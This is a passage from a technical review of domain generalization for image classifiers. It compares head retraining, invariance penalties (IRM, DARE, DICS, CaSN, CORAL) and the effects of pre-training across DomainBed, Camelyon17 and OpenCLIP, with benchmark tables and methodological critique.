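The error on the test hospital fell by almost three-quarters, although the hospitals were easy to tell apart in the BYOL features. Linear invariance is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on this task. IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training on the same features.

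The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. The network trained from scratch was a DenseNet-121 with random starting weights, so the architecture and the pre-training changed as well. Fine-tuning the whole BYOL network would have separated freezing from pre-training. The improvement was also much smaller on the validation hospital, at 2.6 points against 21 for the test hospital. (The refitted head is meant as a floor, but the head without weight decay beat it on the validation hospital, so the estimate there is poor.)

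### How much of the fault lies in the head

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) asked the same question about collections such as PACS and OfficeHome. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a new linear head to images from all domains, including the test domain. They then scored it on other images from the test domain. They call this "cheating", and it corresponds to the third row of the invented decomposition.

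The new head was roughly 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. It was usually almost as accurate as an entire network trained on all domains, though about five points worse on a few. The same kind of head did not reliably do well on features from pre-training alone, so fine-tuning on the training domains had helped. This seems inconsistent with the BYOL result, where features sufficed without any fine-tuning. However, that task had only two classes, tumour and normal tissue, and may not require features as informative as those needed to distinguish 65 kinds of household object.

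Ordinary training thus appears to keep most of the information needed to classify images from a new domain. But a head trained on images from the test domain can also use patterns specific to that domain, such as its class frequencies. Its accuracy shows what information the features contain, but not whether a learner could find it without those images.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to find a better head without cheating. Their method, DARE, rescales the frozen features x of each training domain e by Σₑ^(−1/2), where Σₑ is the covariance matrix, so that every domain has the same spread. It then fits one head, with the constraint that the average feature vector μₑ of each domain must give equal probabilities to all classes:

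softmax(βᵀ Σₑ^(−1/2) μₑ) = (1/k, …, 1/k).

Here β is the head and k is the number of classes. For a new domain, DARE uses the average of the training adjustments. The constraint is meant to stop a domain's overall style from influencing the prediction. But under label shift, the domain averages also differ along the direction that separates the classes, and a strict constraint can remove that direction. In practice, DARE uses a penalty, which is more lenient than a strict constraint.

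The next table compares ways of training a head on the same frozen features. Accuracies are in per cent, averaged here over the test domains that Rosenfeld and colleagues report.

| Head | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.9 | 83.9 | 66.0 | 40.1 |
| ERM with equal weight for each domain | 78.1 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 77.6 | 84.1 | 67.0 | 42.0 |
| DARE | 77.7 | 84.9 | 69.2 | 42.4 |

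DARE gains up to three points over ERM and loses slightly on VLCS, so it still misses most of the accuracy gain that cheating showed was possible. Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that IRM, which had done badly on whole networks, now often beats ERM, and they infer that such methods help mainly by finding a better head. The second row suggests a simpler explanation, because giving each domain equal weight without any penalty matches IRM to within half a point on every collection.

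### What a head cannot recover

Penalizing the head helps little if the network never learned the features the head needs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse a small convolutional network whose images contain one invariant feature, one spurious feature and noise. They prove that ERM learns both features at once, and learns the spurious one faster if it predicts the label better than the invariant one does. A strong IRMv1 penalty from the start of training prevents the network from learning either. If the network is first trained with ERM for long enough, a step of IRMv1 strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one, but if ERM stops while the invariant feature is still weak, the step weakens it further. These last two results assume a linear activation and cover only a single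 step.

Their experiments on the original Colored MNIST are consistent with this account. IRMv1 reached 59.8% in the test domain when it trained a head on frozen ERM features, and 70.6% when it used features from FeAT, their own method. FeAT repeatedly sets aside the images that the network already classifies correctly and trains it to find new features for the rest. A network that could not use colour reached about 72%. An ERM head on the FeAT features scored only 17.3%, so besides features that captured the digits, high accuracy required a training objective that discouraged the head from using colour.

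Chen and colleagues attribute the failure on Camelyon17 almost entirely to the head. On the test hospital, ERM was 74.3% accurate and IRMv1 75.7%, and accuracy varied by six or seven points between runs. A head refitted to a mixture of training and test data reached 95.1% on the ERM features. By that measure, about 21 of the 26 points of error came from the head. Galstyan and colleagues had found that inseparable features were the largest component of the error, but mainly on the validation hospital and late in training, and with large differences between seeds. The main source of error is evidently not fixed for a given dataset or method.

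A new head does not always help. On a wildlife-camera collection in the same experiments, refitting the head with extra data from outside the training domains lowered the average F1 score across species from 28.2 to 23.2.

Fine-tuning can also weaken features learned in pre-training. Zhao, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization*, call a feature silent if it contributes little to classification in the training domains but might contribute more in a new one. A giraffe's horns could be an example if the neck is enough to identify the animal in every training image.

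Their model has one dominant feature, equally useful in both domains, and one silent feature, whose strength in the new domain is γ times its strength in training. If the classes are equally common and the noise has variance σ² throughout, a classifier that keeps both features has the test error

Φ( −(m_d² + γ·m_s²) / (σ·√(m_d² + m_s²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m_d and m_s are the strengths of the two features in training. Take m_d = 1, m_s = 0.5 and σ = 1. The dominant feature alone gives an error of 15.9%. Adding the silent one lowers this to 13.2% if its strength stays the same and to 9.0% if it doubles, but raises it to 25.1% if its relation to the label reverses. Keeping it pays off when γ is above about 0.47. Methods that discard everything unstable guard against the reversal and give up the gain.

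The evidence for silent features comes from comparing two kinds of pre-training on ImageNet. SwAV learns without labels by comparing altered copies of images, so it should retain more differences within each class. The figures are average accuracies on five collections.

| Fine-tuning | Pre-training with labels | SwAV |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| Head first, then the whole network | 64.1% | 64.9% |
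| Averaged weights | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| Both changes | 66.6% | 67.8% |

Training the head first protects the features because the largest errors, which occur early, no longer pass into the extractor. It improved SwAV by 2.1 points but label-based pre-training by only 0.1, as the explanation predicts. This evidence is indirect, however. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly define a silent feature, and they chose hyperparameters using data from the test domain.

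If they are right, some methods for making features class-specific may do harm. The invariance term in DICS pulls all images of a class towards one direction in feature space, which would tend to remove the differences within a class that SwAV preserves.

Information missing from the last layer may also be present in earlier layers. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) fitted heads to intermediate layers and compared them with a retrained last layer. On Colored MNIST, the intermediate-layer heads were 7% more accurate without any test-domain images and 12% more accurate with a few. Galstyan and colleagues' test uses only the last hidden layer, so features that appear inseparable there might still be recoverable from the same network.

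### Current pre-trained networks

Most of these studies used a ResNet-50 or something smaller, but the division between head and features recurs in much larger networks. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests whether classifiers recognise objects outside their usual surroundings, using a frozen DINOv3, a network pre-trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. With an ordinary linear head, the gap between typical and atypical scenes was 23.9 points. Training the head on images with objects pasted into other scenes cut the gap to 6.0 points, so the head accounted for about three-quarters of it. The paper tentatively attributes the rest to the frozen features. More pre-training data did not close the gap, which for an ordinary head grew from 19.3 points with the first DINO to 21.5 with the second and 23.9 with the third. The test covers changes of surroundings within photographs, not a change from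 photographs to sketches.

Pathology networks offer a closer comparison with Camelyon17. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every network it examined strongly encoded the hospital an image came from. It traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other classes from the same hospital. In the BYOL experiment, error was low even though hospital features were linearly readable, but here such features appear to have caused confusion. Few other diagnoses identify what the confused images had in common. In this case they shared a domain, which is the problem alignment is meant to solve, rather than a stable feature like the giraffe's coat.

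Correcting the images and features afterwards has only partly helped. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 pathology networks and still found losses between hospitals after standardising the stains and adjusting the features for each batch. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes their test suite, PathoROB, which covers 34 medical centres and includes Camelyon images. Its robustness index measures whether an image's nearest neighbours in feature space share its tissue or its hospital. The 20 networks scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those with more training data tended to score higher. *HERO* (2026) reports that a new encoder scores higher than the other networks compared, without a loss on ordinary classification, but this is the developers' own evaluation.

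The evidence on invariance is mixed for CLIP, a network that learns from images with captions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained versions of CLIP on selected domains and classes. Versions that succeeded at recognising classes in styles they had never seen them in shared more features between domains than versions that failed. This supports the intuition behind alignment, but it doesn't show that an alignment penalty would create useful sharing. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that simply forcing CLIP's features to be invariant risks erasing what it learned in pre-training.

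### Attention maps

A few heat maps are the most direct evidence about giraffes in a trained network. Miao and colleagues use Grad-CAM on pictures from PACS to compare DICS with RDM, a method that evens out the distribution of losses across training domains. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a convolutional layer by their influence on a class score and adds them up into a coarse map of the image.

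In their examples, RDM responds to a blank background, an elephant's legs and a giraffe's coat, while DICS responds to the elephant's trunk and the giraffe's neck. RDM also labels a horse behind a wire fence as a guitar, apparently because the wires resemble strings. DICS responds to the horse's mane and classifies the image correctly.

These maps illustrate the argument for class-specific features but do little to test it. Miao and colleagues chose the pictures and do not report how often either method responds to a shared feature. They describe wrong predictions for the blank background and the fence, but none for the elephant's legs or the giraffe's coat, the two cases that concern features shared between animals. They also compare DICS with a different method. Comparing it with a version of DICS without the class-specificity loss would have shown whether that loss caused the difference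 in attention.

The image region a network responds to is also a poor guide to which feature it uses. A giraffe's neck has the same patterned coat as its body, so a network that responds to the neck may be using its length or its texture. Chen and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their Grad-CAM pictures by confining the misleading colour to a patch in one corner, away from the digit. With photographs, one could cover the neck in every giraffe picture, then cover an equal area of the body instead, and compare how often each network's prediction changes.

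## What benchmark comparisons show

A benchmark counts errors over all the images of an unseen domain, whereas a heat map covers only one image. Readers can't tell from the count which features caused the errors, but they can tell whether a penalty raises accuracy. This comparison requires every method to have the same network, a similar amount of tuning and the same rule for choosing its settings. DomainBed was built to provide these conditions.

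### The DomainBed procedure

For each method and each collection of images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Hold out one domain, such as sketches, and train on the others.
2. Split the images of the training domains at random into a part for training and a part for validation.
3. Draw the settings at random from fixed ranges. Yang and colleagues, who built CaSN on the DomainBed code, list learning rates from 0.00001 to about 0.0003 and batch sizes from 8 to about 45. A method with a penalty also needs a weight for it.
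4. Train a network with each set of settings and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy.
5. Measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
6. Repeat with new random seeds and with each of the other domains held out in turn, then average.

The usual network is a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, with a new last layer.

Step 4 uses no images from the unseen domain, so the result is a fair estimate of what someone without access to that domain would get. But it tends to select penalties too weak to remove a spurious feature, which can greatly lower accuracy. In the test domain of Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% for IRM, while DomainBed's procedure gives 10.2% for IRM and 10.0% for ERM. CaSN and the other six methods that Yang and colleagues list score between 9.8% and 10.3%, which is what a rule based on colour alone would achieve. The network may also differ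 from the one used in 2019, but such close agreement between nine methods suggests that the selection rule is the main cause of the gap.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method clearly beat ERM under these conditions. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021) compare their method with the DomainBed baselines on seven datasets in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*. ERM averages 66.6% accuracy. Four of the 13 other baselines do better and nine do worse, and the best, CORAL, leads ERM by only 0.9 points. Two of the seven datasets consist of altered MNIST digits, on which nearly all the methods score the same, so the average understates the differences on the other five.

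### Alignment methods on both sides of ERM

Miao and colleagues compare DICS with 23 other methods on four collections. The table shows the methods whose penalties this report has described. The average covers the first four columns. The VLCS column and the figures after ±, which show the variation between runs, come from a table by Bui and colleagues.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average | VLCS |
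|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 59.8 | 77.5 ± 0.4 |
| CORAL | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 61.0 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
| MMD | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 66.3 ± 0.1 | 42.2 ± 1.6 | 23.4 ± 9.5 | 54.1 | 77.5 ± 0.9 |
| DANN | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 65.9 ± 0.6 | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 38.3 ± 0.1 | 58.6 | 78.6 ± 0.4 |
| CDANN | 82.6 ± 0.9 | 65.8 ± 1.3 | 45.8 ± 1.6 | 38.3 ± 0.3 | 58.1 | 77.5 ± 0.1 |
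| IRM | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 57.3 | 78.5 ± 0.5 |
| V-REx | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 46.4 ± 0.6 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 57.8 | 78.3 ± 0.2 |
| DICS | 88.4 | 70.6 | 50.4 | 44.1 | 63.4 | – |

CORAL and MMD both use marginal alignment, but on average CORAL scores 1.2 points above ERM and MMD scores 5.6 points below it. The form of invariance a method imposes therefore doesn't predict how well it performs.

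Much of MMD's deficit comes from DomainNet, where its accuracy varied greatly between runs. On the other three collections, its average is 1.7 points below that of ERM. Most of the deficit for IRM and V-REx also comes from DomainNet, where each is about seven points below ERM. DomainNet has 345 classes, so a penalty that slows the learning of useful features may reduce accuracy more there, but poor tuning could also explain these results.

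TerraIncognita is a rough test of the theory about label shift. Each camera site has its own mix of species, so marginal alignment (DANN) should reduce accuracy and class-conditional alignment (CDANN) should do better. DANN scores 46.7% and CDANN 45.8%, with ERM between them, and the differences are within the variation between runs. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because model selection on the training domains may have favoured alignment penalties too weak to cause the predicted harm.

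### The gains of DICS

DICS has the highest accuracy on all four datasets. It beats ERM by 2.9 to 4.3 points, and its average is 1.6 points above that of the next best method, CB-CORAL, which aims to reduce spurious correlations. Its lead over the runner-up on each dataset is 1.2 points on PACS, 1.0 on OfficeHome, 1.8 on TerraIncognita and 0.2 on DomainNet. Miao and colleagues trained DICS several times on each dataset but give no error bars, so the lead is hard to judge on TerraIncognita, where the accuracies of several baselines vary by a point or more between runs.

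DICS removes the largest share of ERM's errors on PACS (20%), which has seven classes, and the smallest on DomainNet (5%), which has 345. If class-shared features were the main obstacle, DICS should help most where there are many similar classes. Its short memory queue could explain the discrepancy, since it holds few examples per class on DomainNet. Counting confusions between classes that share features would be a more direct test, but Miao and colleagues report only total accuracy.

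Their ablation removes the two added losses in turn. These are its main results:

| Invariance loss | Class-specificity loss | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 85.5 | 46.1 | 65.8 |
| Yes | No | 87.6 | 48.7 | 68.2 |
| No | Yes | 87.8 | 48.7 | 68.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 88.4 | 50.4 | 69.4 |

The invariance loss and the class-specificity loss each add about 2.4 points alone and 3.6 together, so each adds about 1.2 points when the other is already in use. The two losses give the same accuracy on TerraIncognita, and the class-specificity loss does slightly better on PACS. These results don't fit Miao and colleagues' description of PACS as the test of invariance and TerraIncognita as the test of whether the model can distinguish classes. Under that description, the invariance loss should help more on PACS and the class-specificity loss more on TerraIncognita.

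The first row is a larger problem because its two figures are identical to the ERM results in the main comparison. It appears to repeat published numbers rather than report a run of DICS with both losses switched off. That would matter because DICS's very slow encoder update, taken literally, would keep the encoder close to its pre-trained weights. If DICS instead keeps a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder, as MoCo does, that copy is an average of recent weights.

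Either version could raise accuracy without the two losses. For networks pre-trained with labels, Zhao, Zhang and Chen gained about as much accuracy from averaging the weights as Miao and colleagues attribute to either loss. Comparing the last three rows is more reliable, as long as all three used the same update. That comparison supports a gain of about one point, rather than the full 3.6 points, from adding class specificity to invariance.

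Even that point depends on how Miao and colleagues chose the settings. Their headline accuracies on PACS and TerraIncognita come from the best loss weights and queue length in their tables. Lengthening the queue from four batches to sixteen, with the seed fixed, lowers accuracy on PACS from 88.4% to 85.9%, barely above ERM. In the main table, they list validation on the training domains as the selection rule, but they don't say whether they also used it to choose these settings. If they used test accuracy instead, the comparison favours DICS.

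### CaSN under the same procedure

Yang and colleagues tested CaSN using DomainBed's code and a ResNet-50, the same network used for the baselines. They tried 40 random combinations of settings and ran the experiments twice. They copied the baseline results. The table also includes CORAL, which they left out of their comparison.

| Method | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| CaSN | 86.0 | 77.2 |
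| CaSN with alignment penalty | 85.5 | 78.1 |
| CaSN with IRM penalty | 83.5 | 78.2 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 |

The basic version of CaSN scores half a point higher than ERM on PACS and 0.3 points lower on VLCS. CORAL, which relies on the classification loss alone for class specificity, scores higher than every version of CaSN on both datasets.

Yang and colleagues put more weight on accuracy in the worst domain, where they report that CaSN beats all the baselines. On PACS, they list 81.4% for the version with an alignment penalty and 79.3% for ERM. But 81.4% is that version's accuracy on cartoons, and its accuracy on sketches is 80.2%. Its lead over ERM is therefore 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of 1.0 for ERM's accuracy on sketches. Most of the baseline figures in that column are also not the method's lowest accuracy. The PACS row for MLDG duplicates the row for DANN.

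An appendix reports a test on SpuCoAnimals, which has four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. In training, each class usually appears with a particular background. CaSN raised average accuracy from ERM's 80.3% to 84.3%, although ERM's average varied by 4.1 points. In the worst combination of class and background, CaSN raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 9.7%. Balancing the combinations during training, which requires background labels, raised it to 41.1%, and adding CaSN gave 42.0%. These results support the earlier objection that requiring features to be necessary and sufficient doesn't by itself exclude a spurious background.

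### Segment selection on PACS

In 2026, Cheng and Li reported a much larger gain on PACS. They trained on two of the four domains, tested on the other two, and repeated this for all six choices of training pair. Their method averaged 91.4%, compared with 83.5% for ERM, 80.6% for IRM, 83.9% for MMD and 85.7% for CaSN with an IRM penalty. The gain over ERM was largest after training on art and photographs, at 14.5 points, and after training on photographs and sketches, at 11.9. For the other four pairs it was between 4 and 7 points. (The caption claims the best result for every pair, but MMD is 1.2 points better after training on art and cartoons.)

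Cheng and Li's average of 91.4% with two training domains is not comparable to DICS's 88.4% with three. Cheng and Li do not report which network they used for PACS, how many runs they did or how they chose settings. Their ERM scores 88.9%, 91.9% or 92.5% on art, depending on the pair of training domains, while DomainBed's ERM scores 84.7% with three. More training domains should help, so a likely explanation for Cheng and Li's higher scores is a stronger pre-trained network or different training.

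This doesn't invalidate the comparison with ERM if every method used the same network and amount of tuning, but the paper doesn't state that they did. It also gives no PACS result for a new head trained on all the segments, or on randomly chosen ones, so the contribution of the selection step is no clearer than it was for the altered digits.

### The case for domain-specific features

The methods so far try to remove features that vary between domains, but Bui and colleagues argue that some of these features are worth keeping. They call a feature domain-specific if its distribution differs between domains, which is not the same as being class-specific. In their example, a classifier has to tell dogs from fish in photographs and sketches. The photographs show the fish in the ocean and the dogs in a house, while the sketches have no background. Alignment would discard the background because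 it appears in only one training domain, but the background could help classify images from a new domain of photographs.

They support the argument with a theorem about mutual information. If the images in one training domain carry ε bits of information about the label that the other domain does not share, then invariant features carry ε bits less about the label in that domain than the best unrestricted features. The theorem doesn't cover the unseen domain, where the relation between background and animal may differ. It also supports ERM as much as it supports their own method, because ERM can use every feature that predicts the label in training.

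The mDSDI method has two feature extractors. An adversarial domain classifier, as in DANN, trains the first to remove domain information from its features, while the second learns features that predict the domain. A penalty on the covariance between the two sets of features discourages redundancy, and one head uses both sets. The method then holds out each training domain in turn, takes a gradient step on the others, and adjusts the second extractor and the head so that this step also lowers the loss on the held-out domain. This is meant to keep the domain-specific features that transfer.

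mDSDI averaged 67.9% over the seven collections, compared with 66.6% for ERM and 67.5% for CORAL. Bui and colleagues describe this lead as statistically significant. On individual collections, the clearest advantage over CORAL is on DomainNet, at 42.8% against 41.5%, with little variation between runs. On PACS, which they cite as evidence that backgrounds help, the two methods tie at 86.2%.

An ablation on coloured digits shows a much larger effect. The digits are red, green or blue in the three training domains and orange in the test domain. Within each training domain, every class has its own background colour. In the test domain, each class has a background like one it had in training. Invariant features alone gave an accuracy of 65.7% and domain-specific features alone 70.7%, while mDSDI reached 89.7%. Accuracy fell to 81.4% without the covariance penalty and to 80.4% without the step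 that holds out a training domain.

This experiment shows that mDSDI can use backgrounds when they remain informative, as the construction guarantees they do. If each digit in the test domain had been given the background colour of another digit, the same features would have pushed the head toward the wrong digit. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem for when domain-specific features would harm performance in an unseen domain. As in the model of silent features, whether a varying feature is worth keeping depends on the new domain, so their example doesn't refute the case for invariance.

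### Leakage before and during the comparison

A network pre-trained on ImageNet has been trained on over a million labelled pictures, including many breeds of dog, before it sees any image from PACS, even though a benchmark domain is supposed to be unfamiliar to it. High accuracy on the photographs of PACS may therefore have little to do with the method under test. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, cite a recommendation by Yu and colleagues (2024) to use self-supervised pre-training, which needs no class labels, so that labels do not leak into the benchmark. The network could still see sketches and cartoons in pre-training, so the recommendation does not address familiar styles.

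Model selection is another source of leakage. If researchers choose a penalty weight by accuracy on the held-out domain, that domain is no longer unseen. DomainBed's training-domain selection prevents this within one hyperparameter search, but researchers can still revise a method repeatedly after seeing its results on the same few datasets. Published default settings may also carry some information about the held-out domains.

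Results from separate papers are also hard to combine because their settings were chosen in different ways. Zhao, Zhang and Chen used test-domain data to choose settings, whereas Bui et al. and Yang et al. used validation images from the training domains. A gap of one or two points between such papers could come from this difference alone.

### Pre-training on images and captions

Teterwak and colleagues tested how far pre-training determines the results. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about 400 million images with captions. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and pre-training brings each image close to its own caption. For every test image, they computed a score before any fine-tuning:

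score = cos(f_I(image), f_T("A photo of a [class]")),

where f_I and f_T are the two encoders and the class is the correct one. They call this score alignment, but it measures the match between an image and its label, not between domains.

They then fine-tuned the network on the training domains and compared its accuracy on the unseen domain with the earlier score. Accuracy was close to zero for the lowest scores and almost perfect for the highest. They also measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour in the pre-training data, but this similarity predicted accuracy much less well than the score did. Having similar pictures in the pre-training data is therefore not enough, and it matters more whether the network had learned to connect such pictures with the right word.

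For their main comparison, they discarded images that scored above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text, and those below 0.15, where wrong labels were common. They divided the remaining images at a score of 0.21, where accuracy began to rise markedly. The lower limit removed 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet. Label errors on that scale are another reason to be cautious about differences of a point or less on VLCS. The table gives average accuracies over the five collections in DomainBed. Only the last column includes the discarded images.

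| Training | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

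MPA averages the network's weights over the later part of training. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pre-trained network. CLIPood averages the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights and adds a loss based on the text encoder. Each method either limits how much fine-tuning can change the network or smooths out the changes.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit features from pre-training and largely fail to learn new ones. Their results support the first claim better than the second. CLIPood trails a network trained with labels from the target domain by 6.3 points on well-matched images and by 18.7 points on poorly matched ones. But fine-tuning with CLIPood improves accuracy more on the poorly matched images, by 9.0 points against 5.7, although they also left more room for improvement. Those images are also harder, since even a network trained on the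 target domain is 15 points less accurate on them. In most of the collections, poorly matched images tend to show a small object in a larger scene.

### Whether the penalties still help

With the ResNet-50, CORAL beat ERM by an average of 1.3 points over these five collections. With OpenCLIP, it trailed ERM by half a point overall and by 1.2 points on poorly matched images, where general features learned from the training domains should have helped most. The comparison between the two networks is confounded because Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's authors recommended instead of searching for new ones, and a penalty weight suited to a ResNet-50 may not suit OpenCLIP. They also give no error bars in the main comparison.

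Ordinary fine-tuning with ERM lowers OpenCLIP's average accuracy by six points, so a method can beat ERM by a wide margin just by preserving what the network learned in pretraining. Weight averaging alone gains 8.1 points over ERM. ERM is therefore too weak a baseline for judging a new penalty on such a network. A loss that enforces class-specific features would have to improve on weight averaging or MIRO, using the same network and comparably good settings.

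Teterwak et al. did not test IRM, DICS or CaSN, so their results don't show whether those methods would help. Miao et al. and Yang et al. report gains with a ResNet-50, and Cheng and Li do not identify their network. There is therefore no evidence for class-specific losses on large pre-trained networks, while for alignment there is one unfavourable result, with CORAL.

Such methods have the most room to improve accuracy on TerraIncognita. OpenCLIP reaches 92.4% when fine-tuned on images that include the target camera site, while CLIPood, the best method without images from that site, reaches 58.5%. On the poorly matched wildlife pictures, OpenCLIP reaches 83.2% with target-site images, and the best method without them, MIRO with MPA, reaches 24.9%. The network can evidently learn to recognise these animals, but ERM reaches only 16.5% on them and CORAL 16.0%. The well-matched and poorly matched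 pictures also contain different mixes of species, so part of this failure may be due to particular animals as well as unfamiliar sites.
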